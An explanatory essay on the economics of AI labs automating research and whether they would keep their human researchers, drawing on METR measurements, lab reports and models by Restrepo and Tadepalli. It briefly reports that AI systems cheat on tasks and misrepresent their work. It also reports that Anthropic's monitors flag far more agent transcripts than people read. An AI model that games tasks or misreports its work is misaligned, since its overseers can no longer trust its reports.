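# Would a self-improving AI lab cut its human researchers? The economics of keeping them

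## What researchers do at an AI lab, and what it means to automate and to cut them

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their researchers try to make each model better than the last, and they now hand a growing part of that work to the models. Self-improvement means that a lab's AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems. Labs and commentators often call it recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

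A lab in that position would have to decide what to do with its human researchers. The decision depends on whether they still add anything to the research, whether what they add is worth their pay, and whether the firm would dismiss them if it were not. Answering the first question does not settle the other two. Firms sometimes keep staff who cost more than they bring in, and sometimes dismiss people whose work would have covered their pay.

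### The work

Suppose a team suspects that its models would handle long calculations better after training on more worked solutions. Someone first has to decide that this question deserves attention ahead of a dozen others. Someone then designs a test, perhaps comparing two small models that differ only in their training data. Others write the code and assemble the data. The training runs occupy chips for hours or weeks while someone watches for crashes. The team then has to work out whether the difference in results is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and whether the training that improved calculation made the model worse at other tasks. Finally, someone decides whether the change goes into the next major model.

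Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits this cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a standard database of what about 1,000 American jobs involve. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by job title instead. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and allocate compute, the computing power a lab owns or rents. Research engineers write the code, keep runs going, fix bugs and build datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal. Both use experiment compute to test ideas by training and evaluating models. Inference compute runs finished models, including any AI agents that help with the research.

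Besides researchers, an AI lab employs people who raise money, recruit, buy hardware, manage offices and sell the models to customers. Job cuts at a lab may therefore not affect any researchers, and total headcount may grow while the research team shrinks. The line between researchers and other staff is also unclear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use AI agents, uses "researcher" for every member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

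### Stages of automation

In *assisted* research, people do the tasks and AI helps them work faster. In *mostly automated* research, AI does most of the tasks while people choose, check and combine the pieces. In *fully automated* research, AI does all the tasks, including deciding what goes into the next model. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks without a person doing the work.

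Automation arrives task by task, so no lab will cross from one stage to the next on a particular day. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything; at 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises; at 5, there is little or no human involvement. A lab could be at 4 for monitoring training runs and at 1 for choosing which runs to make. Whether AI does "most of the tasks" can also depend on whether one counts tasks, counts hours or judges importance.

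Whether research counts as automated depends on the measure. Measured by hours, OpenAI's research is already mostly automated, but agents still only assist the people who make the decisions. By mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the mid-August figure as agents doing three days' work for every one a researcher does, but the figure measures running time, and an agent can spend eight hours on a week's worth of work or on nothing useful. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.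 People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### How far along the labs are

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly software, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the May 2026 newsletter issue *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,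 2026) updated the plot with tasks that would take people far longer, and reported that capabilities were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

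Twelve hours is a day and a half of work, but there is evidence that AI still can't do most of the tasks that fill a researcher's week. METR also set tasks that call for judgment, and its staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, according to Newsroom America. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

The other evidence comes from work inside the labs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures. With no human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. METR's horizon is the task length at which agents succeed about half the time, so the equivalent for OpenAI's own work is a few hours, well short of the 12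 hours measured on METR's tasks early in the year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, using the models' general benchmark scores to estimate their METR horizons. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times the one Google recorded.

Naam concludes that the charts mislead. But both measurements may be sound and simply cover different tasks. Benchmark tasks come with clear specifications and automatic checks, which researchers' tasks usually lack. Researchers also presumably hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Either way, the in-house numbers are the better guide to whether a lab still needs people.

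*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding about Anthropic, that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with a range of about 1.3 to 3), probably mostly because AI is doing research. A lab can double its pace without cutting any researchers. Outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the finding as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress would follow, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it.

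The labs have published targets for automating research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark notes that Anthropic publishes work on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. DeepMind has said only that such automation should happen when feasible.

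Clark forecast a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He reasons that the field mostly advances by scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, and that AI can already do most of that engineering. In May he did not think AI could invent radically new ideas, but he argued that uncreative systems could still advance the field, only more slowly. OpenAI's target still involves people, because it is a system that works under human supervision. Clark's forecast is about what a system would be *able* to do alone, and a lab could own such a system and still employ researchers.

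### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven at leading labs, four who used to work at one, nine academics, and five from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over whole pieces of research, and eventually runs complete research cycles. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said that generating ideas is easy and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

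The groups disagreed about what lies in between. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one of the plainest statements of the clear-path view came from a professor, who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. People at labs had reason to discount the objections because they had watched earlier ones fail, though they also mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Skeptics pointed out that labs have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

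Events since then favor the labs' side, at least on engineering. One lab researcher guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away, which at four months per doubling meant spring 2027. That schedule implied a time horizon of about 3 hours by early 2026, but Clark reported 12 hours. The argument about ideas and judgment remains open.

The interviews contain little beyond opinion about jobs. A professor in China predicted that once humans become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means", and six interviewees worried about lost jobs or lost relevance. Several proposed defining automation as the point when researchers are no longer needed, which assumes that automation makes them unnecessary. The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and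 referrals.

### Some economics

Whether a firm wants another worker depends on that worker's *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input. One cook in a café kitchen makes 20 meals an hour. A second adds 15, and a third, with hardly any stove left to use, adds 3. The third cook's marginal product is 3 meals an hour however good a cook he is, and hiring him loses money if his hourly wage exceeds what those meals bring in.

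Inputs are *substitutes* when one can do the other's job. A dishwashing machine and a person at the sink are substitutes because there are only so many plates, and the more the machine washes, the fewer are left for the person. Inputs are *complements* when they need each other. A taxi firm with one driver earns nothing from a second taxi until it finds a second driver. An automated researcher may well be a substitute for the engineer who watches training runs and a complement to the scientist who decides which runs are worth making.

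The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses two inputs, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. Say fruit pickers' wages rise 10% relative to the cost of hiring picking machines. A farm that responds with 5% more machines per picker has an elasticity of 0.5; one that responds with 20% more has an elasticity of 2. Economists often write output *Y* from machines *M* and pickers *P* as

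$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where σ is the elasticity. Start with one unit of each, so that output is 1, then multiply the machines by 100 and leave the pickers alone. With σ = 2, output rises to about 30. With σ = 0.5 it rises to 1.98, and no number of machines will ever get it past 2. Below an elasticity of 1, the scarcer input holds output back.

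### Four meanings of "cutting staff"

Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, and a tenth of them leave voluntarily each year. It could dismiss 200 of them and have 300 the next day. It could dismiss nobody and stop replacing those who leave, which would bring the number to 450 after a year and about 295 after five. Or it could replace everyone who leaves with experienced people and hire no juniors. Headcount would stay at 500 and no one would lose a job, but new graduates couldn't get in.

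The remaining sense concerns the human share of the work, and here headcount can rise throughout. Suppose the lab replaces its leavers and adds 100 researchers a year while its use of AI agents grows much faster:

| Year | Researchers | Agent-workdays per working day | Human share of all workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 5,400 | 10% |
| 3 | 700 | 69,300 | 1% |

The lab has dismissed nobody and employs 40% more researchers than it did at the start, but the human share of workdays has fallen from 50% to 1%. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to 1 corresponds to a human share of about 24%, between the first two rows. This share doesn't measure anyone's marginal product. Each of the 700 researchers may be adding more than any of the original 500 did if the agents leave them the decisions that everything else depends on, or almost nothing if the agents make those decisions too.

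## The argument that automated research makes human researchers redundant

If AI agents come to make a lab's research decisions as well as run its experiments, it is natural to expect that the researchers will lose their jobs. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on automated AI research, puts the thought as a question. Labs compete for researchers with enormous pay offers, so what happens if they can run millions of researchers in parallel instead? Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

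1. AI systems can do every research task at least as well as the lab's staff.
2. They do it for less money.
3. The lab can get enough compute to run them on all the research it wants done.
4. People then add nothing to the research, or slow it down.
5. A lab that sees this dismisses them.

### Unnecessary, overpaid or dismissed

"Redundant" can mean that a lab could manage without its researchers, that they aren't worth their pay, or that they have lost their jobs. Imagine a researcher who costs her lab $1 million a year, and agents that could do all her work using compute the lab could otherwise rent out for $3 million. The lab could manage without her, but it is $2 million a year better off keeping her. If the agents become more efficient and the compute needed for her work falls in value to $300,000, she is no longer worth her pay, because employing her loses the lab $700,000 a year. She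 may still keep her job, since the lab might move her to another team, offer her less money, wait for her to leave, or never make a decision.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far automation has gone, warns that automation could leave control over AI with fewer people by "reducing the need for human researchers." But a lab can need its researchers less and still employ all of them. One of the paper's proposed metrics is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute. That share would rise if a lab dismissed people, but also if it kept everyone and bought more chips.

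### From cheap AI to useless people

Premise 1 isn't true yet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) notes that AI systems still cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and fail at some tasks completely. In October 2025, OpenAI was aiming for a system that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028, but its leaders now expect AI to be doing "a significant fraction" of the research by then, "in tandem with our own researchers", as The Decoder reports. Clark thinks models may become creative enough to substitute for researchers in coming up with new ideas, but only if current trends continue.

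If AI does get there, premise 3 looks fairly safe. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A lab with 3,000 researchers and the equivalent of 3 million automated ones would get about 0.1% of its research labor from people. Running that many would take chips away from experiments and customers, so a lab might well choose to run fewer.

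Chan and colleagues also list four things that could slow AI progress even then: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time whoever runs them. Only the hard-to-automate tasks help protect human researchers' jobs. A three-month training run takes just as long without them. Diminishing returns make their position worse, because each extra researcher, human or automated, adds less.

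Premise 4 has a mild version, in which people add nothing, and a harsher one, in which they get in the way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue for the harsher one in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. A research process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and agents can do any part of it almost instantly. Handing over the first 50 hours doubles the speed. Once agents have taken over 90 hours, handing over 5 more doubles the speed from 10 times the original to 20 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it means that the pressure to automate a human step grows as fewer human steps remain. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

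But idle agents could just as well be a reason to hire. If only a person can answer the agents' questions, then answering them is a bottleneck task, which limits total output because nothing else can make up for it. A second person answering questions would put many idle agents back to work, so that person's marginal product would be very high. People slow the research down only if AI could answer equally well and the lab insists on asking people anyway. The case for premise 4 therefore depends on premise 1, and until premise 1 is true, the 80% figure may be a reason to hire more people.

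Even so, labs are handing work to AI quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, agents were putting in 5.7 workdays for every human workday by November. Decisions about research direction and deployment have shifted to AI the least. But Pistillo and colleagues are describing who does, reviews and approves the work. They would call the handoff complete when no person did any of these things, and a lab could reach that point with its payroll unchanged.

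### What a person's work is worth when compute can do it

Even if premises 1 to 3 were all true, most people would still add *something*. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, worked out how much. The paper models an entire economy over the long run, but the reasoning carries over to a lab.

Call α the amount of compute needed to do what one person does in a month. If *L* people and *Q* units of compute are doing some kind of work, the amount that gets done is

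$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

When no amount of compute can do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the economy's compute keeps growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Scientific research is one of his examples of bottleneck work.

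In the model, compute eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the amount of that work would stay fixed, because there are only so many people, while everything around it expanded. The work would become more and more valuable until it was worth spending compute on.

Once that has happened, a person's monthly wage settles at

$$W = A \times \alpha$$

where *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute would produce. Suppose it would take 3 units of compute to reproduce a researcher's work. When she does the work herself, those 3 units are free for something else, and there they produce 3*A*. No employer will pay her more than that, because it could use the compute instead. None can pay her much less, because a rival would outbid it. If she can do several kinds of work, she should do whichever would take the most compute to reproduce, and that is the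 α that sets her wage. How long she trained, or how much the lab once depended on her, makes no difference.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and the economy's *H* workers all have the same α, total output is

$$Y = A\,(Q + \alpha H)$$

Human work and compute now add to each other in producing output, whereas before they multiplied. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, each doing what 1 unit of compute could do, alongside 99,000 units of compute. The workers receive 1% of all income. If compute grows to 999,000 units, they receive 0.1%, but each still earns *A*. This explains the paper's title. People would still have paid work, but the economy would barely shrink if they stopped. Restrepo even finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. When he extends the model to scientific research, scientists'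 work is also valued by the compute it saves.

Human researchers' pay may fall abruptly. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages adjust smoothly. If compute is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, firms automate the task as soon as someone works out how. People who can do the last unautomated tasks earn a premium because the work can't go ahead without them, and they lose that premium all at once when those tasks are automated. An AI lab would be in this position if it could already afford to run automated researchers and lacked only systems good enough to use. Its researchers' pay might be highest just before their work lost most of its value.

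Whether self-improvement pushes the wage down further depends on what AI gets better at. If AI becomes ten times more efficient at everything, α falls to a tenth of its old value but each unit of compute produces ten times as much, so *A* × α is unchanged. If AI becomes ten times more efficient at research alone, α for research falls to a tenth but *A* hardly moves, so researchers' wages could drop by almost 90% unless they have other work to turn to. A lab whose models are best at AI research should expect something closer to the second case.

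The model describes what people's work is worth, but it doesn't include dismissals, because wages adjust until everyone is worth employing. If a researcher's value drops, her wage in the model falls too. A real lab agrees on salaries in advance, so it starts losing money on a researcher whose value drops below her salary.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply to the argument is that AI could be better than people at everything and still leave some work to them, just as a rich country that makes everything more efficiently than its neighbor still gains by trading with it. Benzell and Fradkin describe a version of this reply in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper. In their version, AGI is to humans as humans are to ants, but even ants might have something to offer in trade, because whatever the stronger party does itself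 takes time from something else. They suggest that Restrepo's model could be read as formalizing this idea.

Suppose one unit of compute can produce either 10 experiment designs or 100 programs in a month, and a person can produce either 2 designs or 5 programs. Each design made with compute costs the lab 10 programs that the same compute could have written. Each design made by the person costs only 2.5 programs. So the person should design. Here is what happens in a lab with 10 units of compute that needs 50 designs a month:

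| Arrangement | Designs | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute does everything | 50 | 500 |
| The person writes programs | 50 | 505 |
| The person designs | 50 | 520 |

The person's 2 designs free up 0.2 units of compute, enough to write 20 more programs. This 0.2 is Restrepo's α for the person, and multiplying it by the price of compute gives the person's worth to the lab. That is $40,000 a month if a unit of compute costs $200,000 a month, and $2,000 if it costs $10,000.

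More generally, if a unit of compute costs *p* a month and the lowest monthly salary the person would accept is *w*, the lab gains by employing the person only if

$$0.2\,p > w$$

A person is therefore worth hiring only while a unit of compute costs more than five times their monthly salary. For someone who won't work for less than $10,000 a month, that means more than $50,000 a unit. Below that price, the person still has a comparative advantage in design, but no salary would be acceptable to both the person and the lab.

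The right value for *p* is compute's opportunity cost, which is what the same compute would earn in its best alternative use. This also matters for premise 2, since an automated researcher that costs little in electricity may still be expensive if it occupies chips that customers would pay a lot to use. The opportunity cost could stay high for a long time. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that by the time AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and that most of the money is in those other jobs. A lab that used its chips to replace researchers would then give up a lot of revenue.

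Progress in AI can also change which work the person should do. If a unit of compute can now produce 50 designs a month but still only 100 programs, the person's 2 designs are worth 0.04 units, and programming becomes the better choice at 0.05 units. A person will nearly always have a comparative advantage in something, but that work can pay almost nothing.

A person's comparative advantage can even be in work that isn't worth doing for free. Suppose agents waste 0.25 units of compute a month waiting for the person's decisions. The person's net contribution is then −0.05 units, and the lab would do better without them even at a salary of zero. This is the harsher version of premise 4, and comparative advantage doesn't rule it out.

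Restrepo points out that comparative advantage doesn't imply that entire fields would stay human, though people sometimes read it that way. In the textbook case of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize, and a country much larger than the other makes both goods. In the example, compute still produces 48 of the 50 designs.

### Replacement from the bottom up

In *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an essay he later developed further with Rudolf Laine, Luke Drago describes how the job losses would happen. He considers firms with more than 500 employees, mostly doing ordinary office work, with many junior staff at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Drago imagines an AI agent that does every task 20% faster and 10% better than the firm's analysts, for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than an analyst costs.

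The firm could ignore the agent, fire all its analysts, or adopt the agent gradually. Drago expects most firms to adopt it gradually, asking, "Why fire when you can choose not to hire?" The firm hires fewer graduates as its existing juniors are promoted or leave, so the number of juniors falls without anyone losing a job. Better agents then take over more of the junior work. A firm would normally still hire some juniors to train as future managers. If it expects to need few managers, it has less reason to do so, and hiring can fall well before AI can manage anything.

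The firings come later. At some point the agents do better work when junior staff don't interrupt them, but firms still hesitate, mostly because mass firings would look bad. A recession or a bad quarter gives them an occasion to start. After that, shareholders expect more cuts and competitors have already made them, so firms cut another layer of staff each time AI improves. Eventually only the top executives are left, and some boards may replace them too.

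Drago gives several reasons why this could take a while. Early agents make mistakes that people have to correct. Regulation, unions, skeptical executives or investors, limits on how firms can use the agents, and a long stretch without a downturn could all slow adoption. Some industries also depend on prestige and personal relationships. Drago expects less delay at tech companies, and thinks one or two more leaps in AI could make them largely automatable.

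The essay's argument rests on incentives and includes no data on what firms have done. Its weakest step is probably the claim that competition will force firms to cut unneeded staff. Keeping them puts a firm at a serious disadvantage only if their pay is a large part of its costs, which may not be true of a lab that spends far more on compute than on researchers.

Drago also assumes that AI improves slowly enough for firms to shrink mainly by hiring less. A lab that loses a tenth of its researchers each year and replaces none of them still has 81% after two years. If AI went from doing an intern's work to doing everything in that time, the lab would have to decide what to do with the researchers who remained. Drago accepts that the process could go "a lot faster" if AGI could do every job from the first day, but doesn't work out what firms would do in that case.

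### The researchers in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a lab that does get there quickly. Their scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month as it automates its own research. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI at the time, although, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote, their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Readers may remember it as a story in which the researchers lose their jobs. Here is what the text contains:

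| Month in 2027 | What the staff contribute | What happens to their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| January | Each researcher manages a team of AIs | No change |
| March | AI does the coding; people manage it and judge what is worth researching | OpenBrain keeps its engineers |
| May | As in March | OpenBrain fires or sidelines some people for security reasons |
| June | Most can't contribute; the best still can | No dismissals, and the best work longer hours |
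| September | They can barely follow the research | No dismissals |
| October | Not described in detail | Staff protest when the government considers replacing the CEO, and it backs off |

By June, premise 4 is true of most of OpenBrain's staff, but not of the staff as a whole. Most "can't usefully contribute anymore", and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. But in the same passage, research would slow by 50% if all the people left. AI has raised the pace of algorithmic progress to ten times normal by then, so without people it would be about five times normal. A minority with unusually good judgment presumably accounts for most of that difference.

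The only dismissals in the main story come a month earlier, in May, for security reasons. A contract with the Defense Department requires clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views, along with some AI safety sympathizers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Automation has made these losses "only somewhat costly", which implies that the people were still useful, unlike many of those OpenBrain keeps in June.

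In January the company is also paying many people outside its research staff to record themselves doing long tasks, and it uses the recordings as training data. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the number at roughly 20,000 full-time workers, at a total cost of $4 billion a year.

None of this is evidence about what a real lab would do. The scenario is about the race to superintelligence, and it may lack layoffs only because staffing got little thought. OpenBrain also goes from automated coding in March to an AI better than any human at AI research in September, and its executives might not spend much of that time planning layoffs.

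The scenario still shows that premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 4. It is logically possible for a company's researchers to be useless in June and still employed in October, with enough influence to protect their CEO. The argument also needs the premise that keeping an unneeded researcher is worse for the lab than dismissing her, after counting the severance pay, the secrets she knows and the reaction of the colleagues it wants to keep.

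## When a human researcher still adds to the work

Premise 4 was that people add nothing to the research, or slow it down, once AI can do all of it. So far AI can do only part of it, and automating part of a job often makes the people who do the rest more valuable. Suppose a researcher needs one day to decide what to test and four days to write the code. If agents finish the coding in minutes, she can launch five tests in the five days that one used to take.

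Her gain disappears if agents learn to make her decisions too, or if the lab has no chips free for the extra tests.

### Tasks that only people can do

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a lab that has automated some of its research. He or she tests whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or people. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. We can also use the model to estimate what a researcher is worth as automation spreads.

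Many earlier models add up all research labor into one total, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which someone or something has to do, and describes the lab with three quantities:

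- α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. (Restrepo's α was something else, the compute needed to match one person.)
- *X* is the AI labor that the lab's inference compute supplies, where 1 unit does as much as one researcher.
- *L* is the number of human researchers.

People can work on any task, but AI can work only on the share α. Within a task, human and AI labor simply add up. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, so extra work on one task makes up poorly for missing work on another. If the lab puts everyone where they add most, its research capacity is

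$$R = \begin{cases}\left(\alpha^{1-\rho}X^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)^{1-\rho}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} & \text{if } \alpha \le \frac{X}{L+X}\\[2ex] L+X & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

In the upper case, AI does the tasks it can do and every person works on the others. In the lower case, AI can do so many tasks that its labor is spread thin across them, so some people go back to helping with those tasks.

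Tadepalli doesn't say what one more researcher would add, but the answer follows from the formula. Differentiating the upper case with respect to *L* gives the researcher's marginal product:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial L} = \left(\frac{(1-\alpha)R}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

In the lower case it is 1. The table uses σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation, and one unit of human labor. That unit could stand for a thousand people, because only the ratio of *X* to *L* matters.

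| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Research capacity, *X* = 10 | Researcher's marginal product, *X* = 10 | Researcher's marginal product, *X* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With *X* = 10, an extra researcher is worth the most, about 4.2 units, when AI can do roughly two-thirds of the tasks. Once AI can do 91% of the tasks or more, she is worth 1 unit.

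Suppose a lab has 100 tasks, 100 researchers, and AI labor equal to 1,000 more researchers. If AI can do 70 of the tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of about 14 researchers, while the other 30 get 3.3 people each. The human tasks limit overall progress, so adding a researcher helps a lot. If AI can do 90 tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of about 11 researchers, and the ten human tasks get 10 people each. The human tasks are then hardly a bottleneck, so another researcher adds little more than the same amount of AI labor would, even though AI still can't do ten of the tasks.

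Even when AI can do everything, a researcher's marginal product is still 1 unit, the same as before there was any AI, although the total is now 11 instead of 1. So premise 4 fails in this model. A lab might still decide that 1 unit out of 11 isn't worth her salary, particularly if the same money would buy more than 1 unit of AI labor.

A researcher can also become more valuable while the staff as a whole become less important. If the lab with *X* = 10 dismissed a fifth of its researchers, it would lose 20% of its research capacity at α = 0, 11% at 0.7, 2.5% at 0.9 and 1.8% at 1.

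### How long the high value lasts

The last column of the table shows that more AI labor raises a researcher's value and delays its decline. With 100 units of AI labor per researcher, each researcher is worth 23 units when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and that value doesn't drop to 1 until AI can do 99%. A lab's AI labor would probably grow as its AI became able to do more tasks, so neither column alone describes what would happen.

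Tadepalli estimates how fast both change. On the central estimates, each doubling of a lab's cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that need people by a factor of 2.5 and makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, so the same chips supply 2.1 times as much AI labor. Here is a lab that starts at α = 0.3 and *X* = 10 and keeps the same chips and the same staff:

| Doublings of cumulative research | α | *X* | Researcher's marginal product |
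|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 44 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 93 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 195 | 7.5 |

Researchers' value now rises for longer and then falls slowly. But this depends on AI efficiency, which Tadepalli is least sure of because published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. If efficiency didn't improve, the lab would stay at 10 units of AI labor, and each researcher's value would fall to 1 unit after three doublings.

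Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August. If AI could do the same share of tasks, Anthropic would be in the early rows of either table, where further automation makes researchers more valuable. But the share of work Claude leads may differ from the share it could do unaided, so 26% is only a rough guide.

The model probably overstates the gain. It allows for duplication between parallel projects, so doubling research capacity less than doubles the rate of progress. If doubling the rate of progress takes four times the capacity, an extra researcher in the lab with *X* = 10 could add at most 1.7 times as much to progress as she would have without AI, compared with 4.2 times as much to capacity. Once AI could do everything, she would add 0.3 times as much to progress as she would have without AI.

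The choice of σ has a limited effect on a researcher's peak value. Nobody has measured how well one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by Epoch AI. GATE's range is 0.17 to 0.83. Across that range, with *X* = 10, the peak value varies between about 3.5 and 7.

The model assumes that people can do any task, which is a bigger problem, at least for the staff. An engineer who is good at keeping training runs going may be poor at deciding which runs to make. If she can do only what AI also does, she adds as much as one more unit of AI labor. At α = 0.7 and *X* = 10, she would add 0.38 units, while a colleague who can do the remaining tasks would add 4.1. Automation would make the colleague four times as valuable as before and the engineer less than half as valuable, though they might have the same job title and salary.

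Tadepalli also says that the model isn't suited to full automation, because AI never quite takes over the last tasks in it. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at that task.

### When one bad step spoils the project

In Tadepalli's model, a lab can make up for poor work on a task by doing more of it, but some research doesn't work that way. If the data are wrong, careful analysis of them is wasted. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The quality of each step is multiplied together to give the quality of the result, so if one step is near zero, the result is too.

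Suppose a project has five steps and a researcher has 40 hours for it. If she spends *h* hours on a step, its quality is *h*/(*h* + 2), where 1 is perfect. If she spends eight hours on each step, each has a quality of 0.80. If agents take over three steps, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 0.91.

| Arrangement | Quality of the project |
|---|---|
| She does all five steps at 0.80 | 0.33 |
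| Agents do three at 0.80, she does two at 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Agents do three at 0.95, she does two at 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Agents do three at 0.95 and two at 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Agents do all five at 0.95 | 0.77 |

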